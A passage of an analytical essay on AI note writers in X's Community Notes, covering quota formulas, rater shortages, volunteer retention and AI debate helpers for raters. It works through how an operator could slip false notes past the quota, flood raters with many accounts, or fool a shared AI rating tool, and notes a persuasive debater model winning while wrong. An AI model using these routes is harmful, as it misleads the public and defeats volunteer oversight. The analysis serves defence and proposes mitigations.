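Once X admits an AI writer, it limits how many notes the writer may propose each day. The limit depends on the writer's hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by all the notes counted. X calculates this rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher one. The 14-day rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a writer does not lose quota for correcting posts that few people see.

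| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 12% | 110 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Between 10% and 15%, the formula is:

daily limit = 50 + 3,000 × (hit rate − 0.10)

At a hit rate of 12%, the limit is 50 + 3,000 × 0.02 = 110 notes a day. Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% raises the limit tenfold, so a developer gains a lot by discarding weak drafts. Most people fall well short of this standard. Among human notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% were Helpful and 9.0% were Not Helpful, and the difference gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would normally be held to the minimum limit of five notes a day.

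Other rules limit sudden changes. A new writer may propose ten notes a day until it has submitted 20. After that, its daily limit can be no more than five times its average daily output over the past 30 days, or five notes if that is higher. The limit drops to five a day if at least three of its last five decided notes were Not Helpful, and to two if at least eight of its last ten were.

### One bad writer and many accounts

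The quota keeps the harm small when a single writer proposes only false notes. The writer can propose ten notes a day for about two days. After that, the limit falls to two a day if raters reject nearly all its notes, or to five if they ignore them. The published formula never reduces the limit to zero.

A writer with a good record could do more damage. Suppose it may propose 500 notes a day and its honest notes have a hit rate of 25%. Its operator wants to add false notes without dropping below the 20% needed to keep the full quota:

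- If raters reject every false note, it can propose 20 a day. The 480 honest notes contribute 120 net Helpful notes, the rejections subtract 20, and the remaining 100 are 20% of 500.
- If at least ten people rate each false note but reach no verdict, it can propose 100 a day.
- If fewer than ten people rate each one, the false notes do not affect the 14-day hit rate at all.

An unlucky run of rejections could still trigger one of the sudden cuts. The operator could make that less likely by deleting failing notes before they become Not Helpful, because a deleted note still counts in the total but does not subtract a hit.

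False notes with few ratings would not appear under posts, but the Boston case showed that an unapproved note can still spread through screenshots or Grok.

Using many accounts weakens the quota further, because the published formula limits each account separately. Each account must have a verified phone number and email address, must not already be a Community Notes contributor, and must complete 50 practice notes. A hundred newly admitted accounts could propose 1,000 notes a day for two days. In February 2026, all contributors proposed 77,510 notes, or about 2,770 a day, so the attack would increase the raters' workload by more than a third. After the two days, the same accounts could still propose 500 notes a day even if none of their notes succeeded, as long as raters mostly ignored the notes.

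Such an attack would be easy to notice, since only 65 accounts had begun admission by June. X could respond by limiting the total number of notes from new AI writers. That would protect raters but also delay honest developers who joined at the same time.

The AI quota also does not apply to machine-written notes submitted through ordinary contributor accounts. Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe, the account that CJR found outside the official interface, averaged about 137 notes a day.

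### How far the ratings go

Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten or so ratings needed for Helpful status. These notes had almost no chance of appearing, however accurate they were. The other 46% had enough ratings but not enough agreement, as often happens on contested topics, so more ratings might not help.

The uneven distribution of ratings is a bigger problem than their total number. Purnell's data contain about 33.6 million ratings on 423,915 notes, an average of 79 per note, which would be plenty if they were spread evenly. But people choose what to rate, and popular posts attract far more attention. A note on a national politician may get hundreds of ratings while one on a county's polling hours gets four.

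X's strongest evidence that AI does not overload raters is that the Community Writer produced 52% of Helpful notes with 22% of all ratings, so other writers used nearly four times as many ratings per Helpful note. Purnell found a similar gap for AI writers in general, with 304 ratings per Helpful note compared with 908 for humans.

These figures show that AI notes use raters' time efficiently, but partly because raters check them less. The Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes in June, and each of its notes received on average about 40% as many ratings as a note from anyone else. Some of this gap comes from early deletion, which can remove good notes as well as bad ones.

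Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and contributors help revise, have a more serious shortage of raters. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers 19,146 versions of these notes from their first three months. Collaborative Notes had a median of five raters, compared with 12 for AI-only notes and 23 for human-only notes. Only 1.8% reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI-only notes and 9.0% of human-only notes.

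Human feedback improved the drafts. The final versions scored higher than the first, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among the most useful. But X treats each revision as a new note, so each improvement took more of the raters' time, and only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version returned to rate the second.

De and colleagues suggest carrying some information from earlier ratings over to the next version, using ratings from people who rated both to estimate how others would react. This would require fewer new ratings, but it would also let a misleading revision benefit from a harmless draft's ratings. X could limit the risk by carrying ratings over only when the facts and sources stayed the same.

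Purnell suggests sending raters first to notes from writers whose decided notes usually succeed, which he estimates could nearly double the number of notes shown. But an attacker who had built up or bought accounts with good records would also get faster approval. Notes from new writers would wait longer, even when the writer was the only person with local knowledge. X could set aside some of the raters' attention for randomly chosen notes.

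### Whether volunteers will stay

Critics fear that AI writers will make the shortage worse. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* points out that AI accounts can write notes but not rate them, so people have to check the extra notes. If the backlog keeps human notes from appearing, the people who write them may give up.

Participation by human writers appears to be declining. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40% of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The decline began before X admitted AI writers, so they can't have started it.

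The researchers also tested whether people continue because X displays their work. They compared new writers whose first notes scored just above the threshold for Helpful status with those whose first notes scored just below it. Having the first note displayed raised the chance of writing a second by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the result is inconclusive. An earlier version of the analysis had reported a 5% increase, which Indicator cited to support its warning.

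In May 2025, an outage briefly hid all notes on X, and participation fell to 57% of its usual level. Some people may have stopped because nobody could see their work, but many carried on.

So far there is little sign that AI has driven away large numbers of people. Purnell found that humans wrote about 60,000 to 70,000 notes in each full month from September 2025 to February 2026, with no clear decline as AI output grew. Some contributors object to AI, and 4.8% of the suggestions that De and colleagues studied opposed its use in Community Notes. There is less evidence about raters, because the retention study followed only writers, who make up about 40,000 of the roughly 605,000 people who write or rate in a typical month. Miller and colleagues suggest that rating successful notes is satisfying and may keep volunteers active, but they did not test this.

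### AI help for raters

AI tools could help raters check notes while leaving the voting to the raters. For the false note about polling hours, a tool might open the cited page, highlight the passage about closing times and point out that it concerns a neighboring county. The rater could then check the note in seconds, when it might otherwise take ten minutes.

Li and colleagues propose a debate between models. One model would attack the note by checking its sources, searching for contrary evidence and looking for gaps in its reasoning. Another would defend it, and a human rater would judge the exchange. The researchers hope that people can recognize the better argument even without the time or knowledge to find it themselves.

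Debate fails if both models make the same mistake. If both find the fake local newspaper and neither can open the county's site, they may argue about the note's wording while accepting that the polls close at 6 p.m. The risk is greatest when the helpers and the note writer are versions of the same model and use the same search tools. The more persuasive debater could also win while being wrong, which would bring back helpfulness hacking at the rating stage.

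An AI tool shared by raters in opposing camps could also undermine cross-rater scoring, which relies on the camps not making the same mistakes. In the simplified two-camp model, suppose both camps give a false note an average rating of 0.45. Its helpfulness value is 0.45 − 0.17 = 0.28, so it stays hidden. If the tool is wrong about the note and raises both averages to 0.60, the value becomes 0.43 and the note appears. The same rise in just one camp would bring the value to only about 0.36, and the note would stay hidden. An attacker who fooled the tool could influence both camps without controlling any raters.

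There is little evidence on how well such tools would work on X. De and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which argumentative AI feedback was especially effective at improving notes that people had written, but judging a finished note is a different task. A direct test would give raters a mix of true and false notes and compare their accuracy with no help, with one AI helper and with two models debating. It should include notes based on planted evidence and measure whether raters with different viewpoints start making the same errors.

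X could reduce shared errors by using models from different developers, giving them separate search tools and showing raters the original passages instead of only a summary. It could also ask raters for a first judgment before showing them the AI's arguments, to measure how often the tool changed their minds. Each step would slow rating, and some volunteers might skip it.

AI could also reduce the number of ratings needed by reusing approved notes. Li and colleagues propose matching a note that raters have already found helpful to new posts that make the same claim. If thousands of accounts posted the false closing time, one approved correction could cover many of their posts. But a matching error could attach a correct note about one county's closing time to a post about another county, where the note would be false. Li and colleagues suggest letting users vote against the match separately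 from the note. Those votes would also take volunteers' time, though probably less than rating a new note for every post.
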